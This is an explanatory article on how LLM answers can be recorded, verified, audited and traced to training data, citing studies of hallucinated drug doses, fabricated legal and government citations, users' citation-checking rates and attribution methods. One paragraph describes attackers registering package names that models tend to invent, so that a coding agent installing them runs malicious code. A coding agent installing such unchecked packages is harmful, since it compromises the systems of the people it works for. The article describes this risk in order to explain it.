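# Recording, verifying and auditing AI outputs, and the limits set by how large models are built

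## What does it mean to record, verify and audit an AI answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. People use services built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions and to write reports and software, and other programs act on the results, often before anyone has looked at them. Default trust means relying on an output without first checking it. How reasonable that is depends partly on how often the outputs are right, and partly on whether people can do three things when one turns out to be wrong: find out what the system produced and from what (recording), establish whether a given statement was true (verification), and judge whether the system as a whole meets some standard (auditing). Since at least 2021, researchers have worried that large models make these activities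 difficult, because the usual way of training a model keeps no link between a statement and the documents behind it.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that might follow. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

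Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining. The training software feeds text to the network, which predicts each next token. The software compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It does not record which document caused which adjustment, and training on later text keeps changing the same weights.

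Developers usually add three more training stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and responses. Preference alignment trains it to favour responses that human or machine raters preferred. The last stage rewards it for correct answers to problems that software can check, such as those in mathematics. The responses that raters prefer can be false. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from a preference dataset in which the preferred reply to a question about ketchup states that in the US all processed food sold in bottles counts as a smoothie.

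To answer a question, the software joins the user's text to a hidden instruction from the provider (the system prompt), splits everything into tokens and runs the network, which gives each possible next token a probability. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the network again, until the model produces a stop marker. The pick is often a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", without looking anything up. Its training text included a great deal about Darwin, and many questions about who wrote other books, from which it could learn how such questions tend to continue.

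A search engine looks things up in an inverted index, its central data structure, which lists the documents that contain each word. Jurafsky and Martin build a small one from four documents: "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?", "Sweet sorrow", "How sweet is love?" and "Nurse!". The entry for "sweet" points to documents 1, 2 and 3, and the entry for "love" to documents 1 and 3, so a search for "sweet love" finds documents 1 and 3. Google compares its own index, which covers hundreds of billions of webpages, to the one at the back of a book. A page found this way may be wrong, but the reader can open it, whereas a model's weights contain no such pointers to documents.

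### Knowledge from weights and knowledge from documents

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. Metzler, Tay and colleagues described its weaknesses early, in *Rethinking Search* (2021). They called language models "dilettantes" that were prone to hallucination (producing plausible but false statements) and could not justify their output by referring to documents in their training data. They attributed much of this to the fact that models learn sequences of terms but not which documents the terms come from, who wrote them or how authoritative they are. They thought the problem could be fixed by replacing the index with a single model that would both answer questions and cite its evidence.

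A different remedy caught on, and it kept the index. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a retriever fetched the passages that matched it most closely, and the model wrote its answer with those passages in its input. Jurafsky and Martin now teach retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a system that fetches passages, puts them into a prompt with the question, and calls the model. A user who asks when *The Magic Flute* premiered can then get "1791" along with the page that gives the date. A deep research agent extends this by searching many sources in several steps and writing a cited report.

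RAG restores the pointer to a source, but the answer still depends partly on the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, their system was still right 11.8 per cent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. When it wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved document had a strong influence at the start, but after the first word the model could finish the title without depending on any particular document. The system was tiny by present standards, so the percentage is a poor guide to current ones. But any RAG answer draws on both documents and weights, and the text does not show which words came from which.

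Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, base their account of the problem on the distinction between non-parametric content, which a system retrieves from outside, and parametric content, which the model absorbed in training. A system can cite non-parametric content either by retrieving it before writing or by writing first and then looking for support. Parametric content is much harder to cite because training turns text into internal numbers without keeping a map back to individual documents. A great many training documents also usually shape any one output, so there may be no single source to name.

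### Records, verification, audits and two kinds of provenance

A record is stored evidence of what a system was given, what it did and what it produced. Verification means establishing whether a particular claim is true or supported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside inspection of leading AI companies, defines verification in much the same way and separates it from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. In an audit, someone other than the producer examines whether a system's outputs meet a stated standard. The paper is about auditing companies' safety practices rather than single answers, but auditing an answer also requires an outsider, evidence and a standard.

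There are two kinds of provenance. Source provenance is where the content of a claim came from, and system provenance is which model or person produced a text, and under what conditions. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) deals with system provenance when it discusses attributing a text to a model, the model's owner or the person who prompted it.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example of a false claim that is well recorded. A research agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test against a baseline of 52.3, and claims a gain of 5.8 points. Both scores match the logs, but the baseline ran on a different version of the test, so the comparison is invalid. The log does make the flaw quick to find. Comparing two configuration lines takes about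 three seconds in the example, while rerunning the experiment would take about 40 minutes of computing and only confirm the 58.1.

The Darwin answer is the opposite case, a true statement that any library catalogue confirms but nobody can trace to particular training texts. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports an output, and call a training source contributive if it helped to cause the output. A catalogue can corroborate the Darwin sentence whichever model wrote it, even if no model was trained on that catalogue. Contribution is specific to one model, and training data attribution aims to estimate it.

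An answer can also cite good sources without the reader knowing which system wrote it. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six AI services about drug doses. The medical service OpenEvidence cited real and relevant sources in all 18 of its scored answers, but did not disclose which version of its software had written them. As *VOW* (2026) points out, customers of a closed service can receive the output of an inferior model without knowing it. Even knowing which system wrote a text does not establish that the text is correct. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that a human analyst short of time and information can write a report of a software flaw with as little substance as a machine's.

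A citation can meet some of these demands without meeting others. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, distinguishes three functions of citation in scholarship: it lets readers check a claim (verification), acknowledges the people whose work the author used (credit), and traces where information came from (provenance). Silvello observes that research on language models has concentrated almost entirely on verification. Suppose a model writes a sentence from its weights and the system then finds a webpage that agrees with it. The reader can check the sentence, but the credit goes to someone who may have contributed nothing, and the origin stays unknown. For this reason, researchers distinguish citation support, also called citation correctness (whether the cited source backs the claim), from citation faithfulness (whether the model used that source to produce it).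 Silvello considers training datasets "in practice, lost to citation", because methods for estimating their influence require heavy computation, give only approximate results, and produce nothing like a reference.

### One dose, followed through

The study by Hambrick and colleagues contains a good example of a single claim on which a lot depends. Between July and September 2025, six investigators gave three hypothetical cases to the free versions of the six services. One patient was a two-year-old girl weighing 10 kg, with kidney and liver failure, who was on a blood-filtering machine and needed the antibiotic meropenem. In one answer, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg a day as a continuous infusion and stated that this came to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Current models may well do better, but the requirements for holding them to account for such a statement have not changed.

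A full record would contain the exact question, any earlier conversation, the system prompt, the model and its version, the sampling settings, any documents the system retrieved, and the complete answer with its links. An ordinary user cannot get all of this. Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence gave no version. When the investigators copied answers out of Gemini, some reference numbers lost their links, so three of Gemini's six sources could not be checked. Someone has to save the record when the system produces the answer, because asking again cannot reconstruct a lost one. Each investigator put the same prompts to one service three times in fresh browser sessions, and the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50 per cent for OpenEvidence and 469 per cent for ChatGPT, relative to the lowest dose.

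The first step in verifying the meropenem dose is arithmetic. For a 10 kg child, 320 to 400 mg a day is 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour, a tenth of the stated rate. A nurse who set the pump by the hourly figure would give more than 3,000 mg a day. A reader can find this discrepancy without consulting any source. Whether the daily figure is right is a medical question. The investigators' reading of the literature put the proper dose at 80 to 120 mg per kilogram per day, or 800 to 1,200 mg for this child. By that standard, the recommended daily dose was too low and the hourly rate too high.

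The result of a check can depend heavily on the standard used. Across all three cases, Claude's doses scored 69.3 per cent for agreement with the investigators' consensus and 27.7 per cent for agreement with Lexicomp, a drug reference common in hospitals. Qian and Ge argue that verification is always relative to a specification, which sets the property being tested, the evidence that counts and how much remaining risk is tolerable. They say auditors should declare this specification before they start. Otherwise, two people can both call a dose "verified" and mean different things.

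Audits exist because checking one dose reveals very little about the service that produced it. Hambrick and colleagues in effect carried out a small audit. They were outsiders who agreed on the right doses before entering any prompt and scored every service by the same rules. Agreement with their consensus averaged 63 per cent, ranging from 28 per cent for Gemini to 94 per cent for OpenEvidence. Three cases are a small sample, and the investigators saw only what any customer sees. Brundage and colleagues argue that meaningful assurance requires access to non-public information, and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

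The effort required limits how much anyone can record, verify and audit. Qian and Ge distinguish the effort of putting an output into checkable form, of checking it, and of finding out how far to trust the check. For the meropenem answer, putting it into checkable form means extracting weight, dose and infusion rate from a page of prose, and checking it means doing the arithmetic and searching the literature. Finding out how far to trust the check takes more effort when the checker is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another, because someone then has to test the judge.

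### The strong claim

Some people draw the sweeping conclusion that large models trained to predict the next token cannot be held to account for their answers. They argue that the weights do not link an answer back to its sources. Training favours probable text, and a wrong drug dose can be as probable as the right one. They add that sampling may produce a different answer when a question is repeated, and that the models produce far more text than people can check.

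The premise about sources, put forward by Metzler and colleagues and by Huang and Chang, is the best established, at least for models trained in the ordinary way, but it does not by itself prove the whole conclusion. Ordinary software can store a prompt and an answer, and checking the meropenem rate with a calculator revealed the error without any knowledge of Claude's training data. The missing index does prevent us from explaining which texts led the model to that figure. Huang and Chang did not consider even this hopeless, and suggested training models on text tagged with source identifiers. The strong claim holds in full only if the way models are built obstructs recording, verification and auditing alike.

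## Do people check AI answers before relying on them?

Being able to verify an answer matters little if nobody tries to. Many AI services put links to sources beside their answers, so researchers can count how often people look at them. These counts are low, but they measure different things, from hovering over a link to opening it, and none captures every way of checking.

### What citations do to trust

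Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied trust and checking together in an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. In March 2024 they recruited about 300 people through Prolific, an online panel, and invited each to ask a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see answers with zero, one or five citations. The website found the links through a Google search after ChatGPT had answered, so they could corroborate an answer but had not contributed to it. Some participants instead got links found for other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might come with a link to a page about sales software. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

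Answers without any citation already received an average trust rating of 7.73. Citations raised the ratings, and five did no better than one. Participants trusted answers with relevant links more than answers with random ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even random links raised trust. However, the only comparison between random links and no links that they describe in detail covers answers whose links participants had inspected. Those answers averaged 7.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from 7.73, so random citations seem to raise trust only when people don't check them.

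Participants inspected the citations on just under 10 per cent of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976), although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. Even this is a generous count, because holding the mouse over a citation number until a web address appeared counted as inspecting it, whether or not the participant opened the page.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but the experiment cannot establish whether the lower trust or the checking came first. Ding and colleagues favour the view that doubt leads to checking, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them. Seeing an irrelevant web address may instead have lowered the rating. Their comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the result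 look more certain than it is. Participants also had nothing at stake, since they earned two dollars whatever they believed.

### How often people open the links

Records of ordinary browsing avoid that last problem. Pew Research Center analysed the online activity of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58 per cent of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, and they very rarely clicked on the sources it cited. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), whose figures match Pew's and probably come from the same data, reports that people did so in 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent where there was no summary. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of pages with a summary and 16 per cent of pages without one. The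 data are observational, and Google may show summaries for questions that need less follow-up, but the differences remained after the researchers controlled for several features of the queries.

Other methods give higher figures. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a usability study in which people clicked on links inside the summary in 7.4 per cent of cases on desktop and 19 per cent on phones. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots, in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems such as Qwen, whose references were less accurate. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most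 users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. This figure is self-reported and is a share of users rather than of answers. The survey was also part of a study by a publishers' association, whose members lose income when readers don't visit their sites.

When a reader doesn't open a cited link, that is only weak evidence of blind trust. The reader may already know the answer, may check it elsewhere, or may have asked about something that hardly matters. Roughly, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in fifty is wrong and that acting on a wrong one would waste an hour. The expected loss is 72 seconds, so a two-minute check is a poor use of time. But if a lawyer's brief cites thirty cases,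 and each independently has a one-in-fifty chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, and a single invented case can end in a penalty. A habit of not checking that does little harm in everyday searches can therefore be reckless in a court filing.

Software can act on an AI output before any person sees it. For example, coding agents can install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded by name from a public registry. If a model invents a package name, the download normally fails, which serves as a crude check. But a successful download doesn't show that the package is the right one, because on many registries anyone can claim an unused name. An attacker who guesses which names models tend to invent can upload malicious code under one of them, and that code runs when an agent installs the package.

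### Invented references in courts and government

Courts are a good place to look for unchecked outputs, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, writes that as of November 2026 courts worldwide had since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. The count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of the decisions concern people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings.

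The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because it contains only fabrications that someone noticed and a court then wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. That number must be large. In a summer 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work. The 2,000 decisions do show that courts regularly deal with failures to check AI output, and that these failures continued despite three years of publicity about the first case.

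Similar errors have reached government policy. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new funding notices for its programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required grant recipients to teach "body literacy" and cited seven articles in support. Two counties and several health and education groups sued. According to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026), US District Judge Christopher Cooper found that two of the seven articles appeared to be entirely invented and that three more could not be found in the journals credited with them. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) granted part of the plaintiffs' request and barred the department from implementing the policy until a final ruling.

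Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which quotes the judge's opinion at length, reports that one of the plaintiffs' lawyers found the errors by looking up each citation and listed the results in a sworn declaration. The three misplaced articles resembled real ones by the same authors, but the real ones did not support the department's claims either. One was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, which the department had cited for a claim about adolescents' decisions. The references also mattered legally, because Congress had reserved three quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation had already proven effective.

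Cooper called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but this is an inference from the pattern of errors, and no one has established which system, if any, produced them. The injunction is preliminary and did not rest on the references alone. Public Citizen, which sided with the plaintiffs, quotes the court's criticism of several "unexplained criteria" in the policy. Still, a department with its own scientists published the notices without anyone catching five bad references out of seven, and it had already cut tens of millions of dollars in grants when the plaintiffs sued. It had a warning in 2025, when *The Washington Post* found that a White House report on children's health, led by the department's secretary, cited several studies that did not exist.

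Private firms that sell expertise have the same problem. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reported in June that a publication on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. Institutions also use models to help make decisions. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) describes a May ruling on cuts to US humanities grants, in which Judge Colleen McMahon criticised how officials had used ChatGPT when deciding which grants to end. McMahon blocked the cuts because they were unconstitutional and the officials had no authority to direct them, so the ruling does not set a standard for how much checking is enough.

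### Who has to check

Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court, whether a lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) added this requirement by amending Rule 2.515. The amendment replaced local orders in several of the state's judicial circuits, which had required people to disclose any use of AI in their filings and to certify that the contents were accurate. A court may punish a breach of the amended rule with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond.

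The same rule already required signers to vouch that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualifier, so on its plain wording, a signer who sincerely believed an invented case was real has still made a false representation. The amended text does not mention AI, and a companion order forbids lower courts to require disclosure of its use. Florida has in effect given up on system provenance in its courtrooms. A judge need not find out which program wrote a paragraph, because the person who signed it is responsible for it either way.

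New York's Part 161 names AI directly. According to *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026), it requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limits, and to make sure that their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities. Black, an attorney, considers both states' rules redundant because lawyers always had a duty to read the cases they cite, and sees the many invented cases as a problem of competence rather than technology. Black seems right about the duty, and Florida's court gave uniformity as its main reason for the change. But Black also recalls that judges used to give lawyers the benefit of the doubt over a wrong citation, assuming that whoever drafted the brief had read the cases. That assumption was reasonable when producing a convincing citation usually meant finding the case first, but it is much weaker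 now that a model can produce one in a second.

Some checks take little effort. The Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation for which Hicks writes, offers a tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. A careful reader still has to check whether a real case supports the point. A service that tracks later rulings can show whether a court has since overturned the case. None of these checks will catch an argument that subtly concedes the client's position, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

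All these rules put the burden on whoever uses the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that providers should share it. Their main worry is "careless speech", meaning subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers, confidently stated, that fool experts as well as lay people. They searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state bodies, so they propose a new duty on providers to minimise careless speech. Providers have tended to rely on disclaimers. Google advised Gemini users to double-check its responses and offered a feature for doing so, but warned that the feature could also make mistakes. The case for a duty on providers is strongest for people such as someone asking a medical question at home, whom a rule about signatures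 doesn't protect.

### When is it reasonable to trust without checking?

Nobody can check everything they hear, and philosophers disagreed about when we may believe other people long before computers existed. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it, a view now called anti-reductionism. David Hume held that we should believe testimony only as far as our experience of its reliability supports. Philosophers now call Hume's view reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary evidence from observation.

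Reid's defenders argue that Hume's standard would leave us knowing very little. Most people have never verified their own date of birth, and children have to believe a great deal before they can check anything. Hume's defenders reply that a general permission to believe allows people to be gullible. People lie and make mistakes, and an adult listener usually has some evidence about who is reliable on which subjects.

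Reid's view is hard to extend to a language model, because he based the permission on a natural human tendency to speak the truth. Wachter and colleagues call models "incidental truth tellers", which produce accurate statements through probability and human feedback without intending to. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. The comparison fits only partly, because Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to manipulate an audience and a model need not want anything. Training on human preferences can still favour assertive answers, which can affect readers in a similar way. "Incidental" also understates the role of accuracy in training, since the last stage of current training rewards correct answers.

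A follower of Reid could argue that a model passes on the testimony of the people who wrote its training text, most of whom were trying to tell the truth. This argument works fairly well for the authorship of *The Origin of Species*, which thousands of people have asserted, but not for an invented court case, because no one ever asserted that the case existed. The reader can't tell from the sentence itself whether there is any testimony behind it.

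Another difference is that a model has nothing to lose by misleading people. A person can lose a reputation, a client or a licence, and Florida's rule depends on signers facing that risk. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, says that trusting a person involves judging their competence, sincerity and care. Engineers can test a machine's competence, and its makers can be sincere about what it does, but a machine cannot care about anyone. The column concludes that people should use machines in a "low-trust mode", as they would deal with an unfamiliar merchant.

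However, having no stake in being believed removes a motive for lying as well as a motive for honesty. A thermometer has no such stake, and people rely on thermometers because they have proved accurate. On this view, a good track record is reason enough to trust an answer, whatever kind of speaker it comes from. Hume could accept this, since he asked for that sort of evidence. The track-record argument is the best one for trusting AI by default, and it justifies relying on a model for many everyday questions.

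Trusting a system on its track record requires an actual record, and most users do not have one. Someone who opens one cited source in a hundred mainly learns that the answers read well, because they remember every unnoticed error as a success. The record also has to cover the kind of question being asked. Chip makers raise the speed of a chip until errors appear, then warn customers against running it that fast. According to the column, nobody has managed to define a similar safe operating range for language models, so success with history questions is a poor guide to drug doses. Providers also replace their models, and the old record may not apply to the new version. Users can instead rely on the word of someone who has tested the system properly and who, unlike the model, has a reputation to lose.

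## Can a model's answer be traced to the data it was trained on?

A reader who wants to know where a model got a claim can ask the model, but the reply is only more generated text and may name a source that does not exist. The alternative is to work backwards from the answer to the training documents. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) rules this out for current models, saying that they "do not maintain, and cannot in general recover" a link from the text they generate to the documents that supported it. Models do not maintain such a link, but somebody else may be able to recover it, depending on what they have besides the weights and what they mean by a source.

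### How training mixes documents together

For each adjustment to the weights, the software takes a small batch of documents and computes the loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's predictions were. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

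new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate sets the size of the step.

If a weight starts at 0.20 and three documents change it by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02, it ends at 0.24. Nobody can work out those three changes from 0.24 alone, because countless other series of changes end there too. A real model has billions of weights, so more information about each document survives than this example suggests. But the changes also interact. The software computes each gradient from the current weights, so an early document alters every later change. AdamW, the training procedure that most developers now use, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale the next step.

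A large model's weights seem far too small to hold an index of its training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data for OLMo-2-32B contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. At about four bytes of text per token, that is roughly 18 terabytes. The model's 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill about 64 gigabytes, so the text is nearly 300 times the size of the model. On average, the model has ten weights, or 20 bytes, for each document of about 1,440 tokens. Labelling every token with its source document would take another 18 terabytes, because each label needs four bytes to identify one of 3.2 billion documents.

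The original text still exists, though, and would fit on one large hard drive.

### From "no index" to "no source"

The argument that nobody can trace a statement a model makes from its weights starts from two points Huang and Chang made about parametric content: training keeps no map back to the documents, and many documents shape any one output. The argument also has to assume that someone can name the source of a statement only if the model contains a pointer to that source or a single document is responsible for the statement.

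Huang and Chang seem right about both points, but the strong conclusion depends on a further premise, which is weak and which people rarely state. Webpages don't contain an index of themselves either. Google builds one separately from copies of the pages, and anyone who has a model's training text can do the same. A statement with many sources can also be traceable, since a historian who relies on forty documents can cite all forty.

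If three billion documents all contributed equally to an answer, a reader would learn nothing from a list of them. The usefulness of a list of sources therefore depends largely on how concentrated the contributions are, which researchers can try to measure.

### Measuring what a document contributed

The most direct way to find out what a document contributed to an answer is to remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. This takes a full training run for each document, and the result can mislead. If fifty documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing because the other forty-nine are enough, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the fifty contributed.

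Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of adding or removing a document without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula

influence of document z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained weights, and f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability the model gives a certain answer. The term ∇L(z, θ) is the document's gradient, which determines how training on the document once more would change each weight. H is the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every weight, which describes how steeply the training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts the weight changes for how much they would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The term ∇f(θ) then converts the adjusted weight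 changes into a change in f.

Suppose a model has only one weight, the document's gradient is −2, the curvature is 4 and the answer's gradient is 3. Training on the document would raise the weight by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and f would rise by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If there are N training documents, adding one extra copy of this one has 1/N of that effect.

For a model with 32 billion weights, the Hessian has about 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Each document's gradient has one entry per weight, so storing the gradients for every OLMo document at two bytes per entry would take about 200 million terabytes.

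Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the Hessian with a simpler approximation called EK-FAC and computed the training gradients for dozens of questions at once. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, whereas earlier work had stopped at 300 million, but they could still search only a fraction of the training text. They found that a few sequences of text have far more influence than most, but that influence is still spread over many sequences, so typical outputs do not come from memorising a handful of them. This spread supports the premise about many contributors, but because influence is so uneven, a ranked list of documents could still be informative.

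The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, but developers stop large training runs earlier, and many sets of weights may be equally good. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly. The functions approximate only how the weights would shift if the document counted for more while the model stayed close to its present weights and predictions.

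Newer methods follow the training run itself. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from a formula for what happens to the loss on a test example v if the software leaves document z out of training step s:

change in loss ≈ η ∇ℓ(θ_T, v)ᵀ × ∏(I − η_t H_t) × ∇ℓ(θ_s, z)

The learning rate η and the document's gradient at step s give the size of the missing nudge. Each factor in the product describes how one later training step stretched, shrank or turned that nudge. The remaining gradient, taken at the final weights θ_T, converts the result into a change in the loss.

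Deng and colleagues compared such estimates with actual retraining. Earlier methods assumed a simpler training procedure than AdamW. Correcting this for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, raised the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.67 even after the correction, depending on the learning rate. Accuracy fell when the learning rate was high and when many training steps followed the document, because small errors accumulate. Estimates are therefore likely to be less accurate for documents near the start of a long pretraining run. The method also needs a log of which documents the model saw at each step and at what learning rate. A developer who keeps this log can make much better estimates later, so poor record-keeping accounts for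 some of the difficulty.

### Searching the training text

Finding out whether a sentence appears in the training data takes no gradients at all. OLMoTrace, the system that Liu and colleagues built, searches the training text for the model's own words. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every run of tokens in the answer that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps only the longest version of each run, and no run may continue past the end of a sentence.
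2. It selects the most distinctive runs by multiplying together the frequencies of their tokens, so that long runs and rare words rank highest. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 runs.
3. It fetches up to ten passages of training text that contain each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer, using a standard search formula called BM25, and colours the matches by relevance.

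The search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. A phrase can then be looked up like a word in a dictionary, with each comparison halving the part still to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which involve the most computing, on answers from 98 conversations with OLMo models. These steps took 4.46 seconds on average on one server with 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and no AI chips. An index to the training data is therefore feasible if it is stored on disk beside the model.

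In one example, OLMo generates the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlights the words and shows training documents that contain them, often with the address of the original webpage. In another, OLMo generates a Tolkien-style story containing the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", which OLMoTrace finds in hobbit fan fiction.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence or a citation for it. The model might have learned about the Space Needle from other pages with different wording, and would perhaps have written the same sentence without the matching page. That page may also be wrong, or may mean something else in context. A match does establish that the words were in the training data, which is more useful for checking whether a striking phrase is original than whether a claim is true.

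Exact matching also misses anything the model has reworded. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) address this problem for software, where a model may copy code and rename its variables. Their system uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar pieces of code, then compares short fingerprints of each. On a test collection of 100,000 pieces, it matched or beat the standard plagiarism detector for fragments of 30 tokens or more, and its search time grows much more slowly with the size of the collection. They limited the system to exact and renamed copies. They argue that when a model has changed the code more than that, it may have adapted one source or generalised from many, so there is no single right answer.

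### Tests with invented facts

With real training data, nobody knows the correct answer that a tracing method should give. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by further training Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on fictitious documents. Some described new functions that always return the same value. Others gave rules for sorting objects, such as sending vehicles to a queue called Birch or one called Cedar depending on whether they had stalled. Because these facts existed nowhere else, the researchers knew which documents had taught each one.

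The researchers then asked the model about each fact in wording that the training documents had not used, and used ten methods to rank the documents by how much they contributed to the answer. If N documents taught a fact, a method's recall was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top N.

On the function task, TRAK, a widely used method that compares compressed gradients, had a recall of about 0.9 when one document taught each fact, but below 0.1 when 50 documents did. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods did badly throughout. Irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

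Yu and colleagues found two faults in the methods behind these results, so the results may not show that a fact becomes untraceable once many documents contribute to it. First, the methods averaged over every token in a training document, which may contain hundreds of tokens but only a few that state the fact. Second, the methods used the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − p, so a token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence counts for only a hundredth of what it would without that factor. Once a model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state the fact are often the ones it predicts most confidently, so the methods often gave those tokens the least weight.

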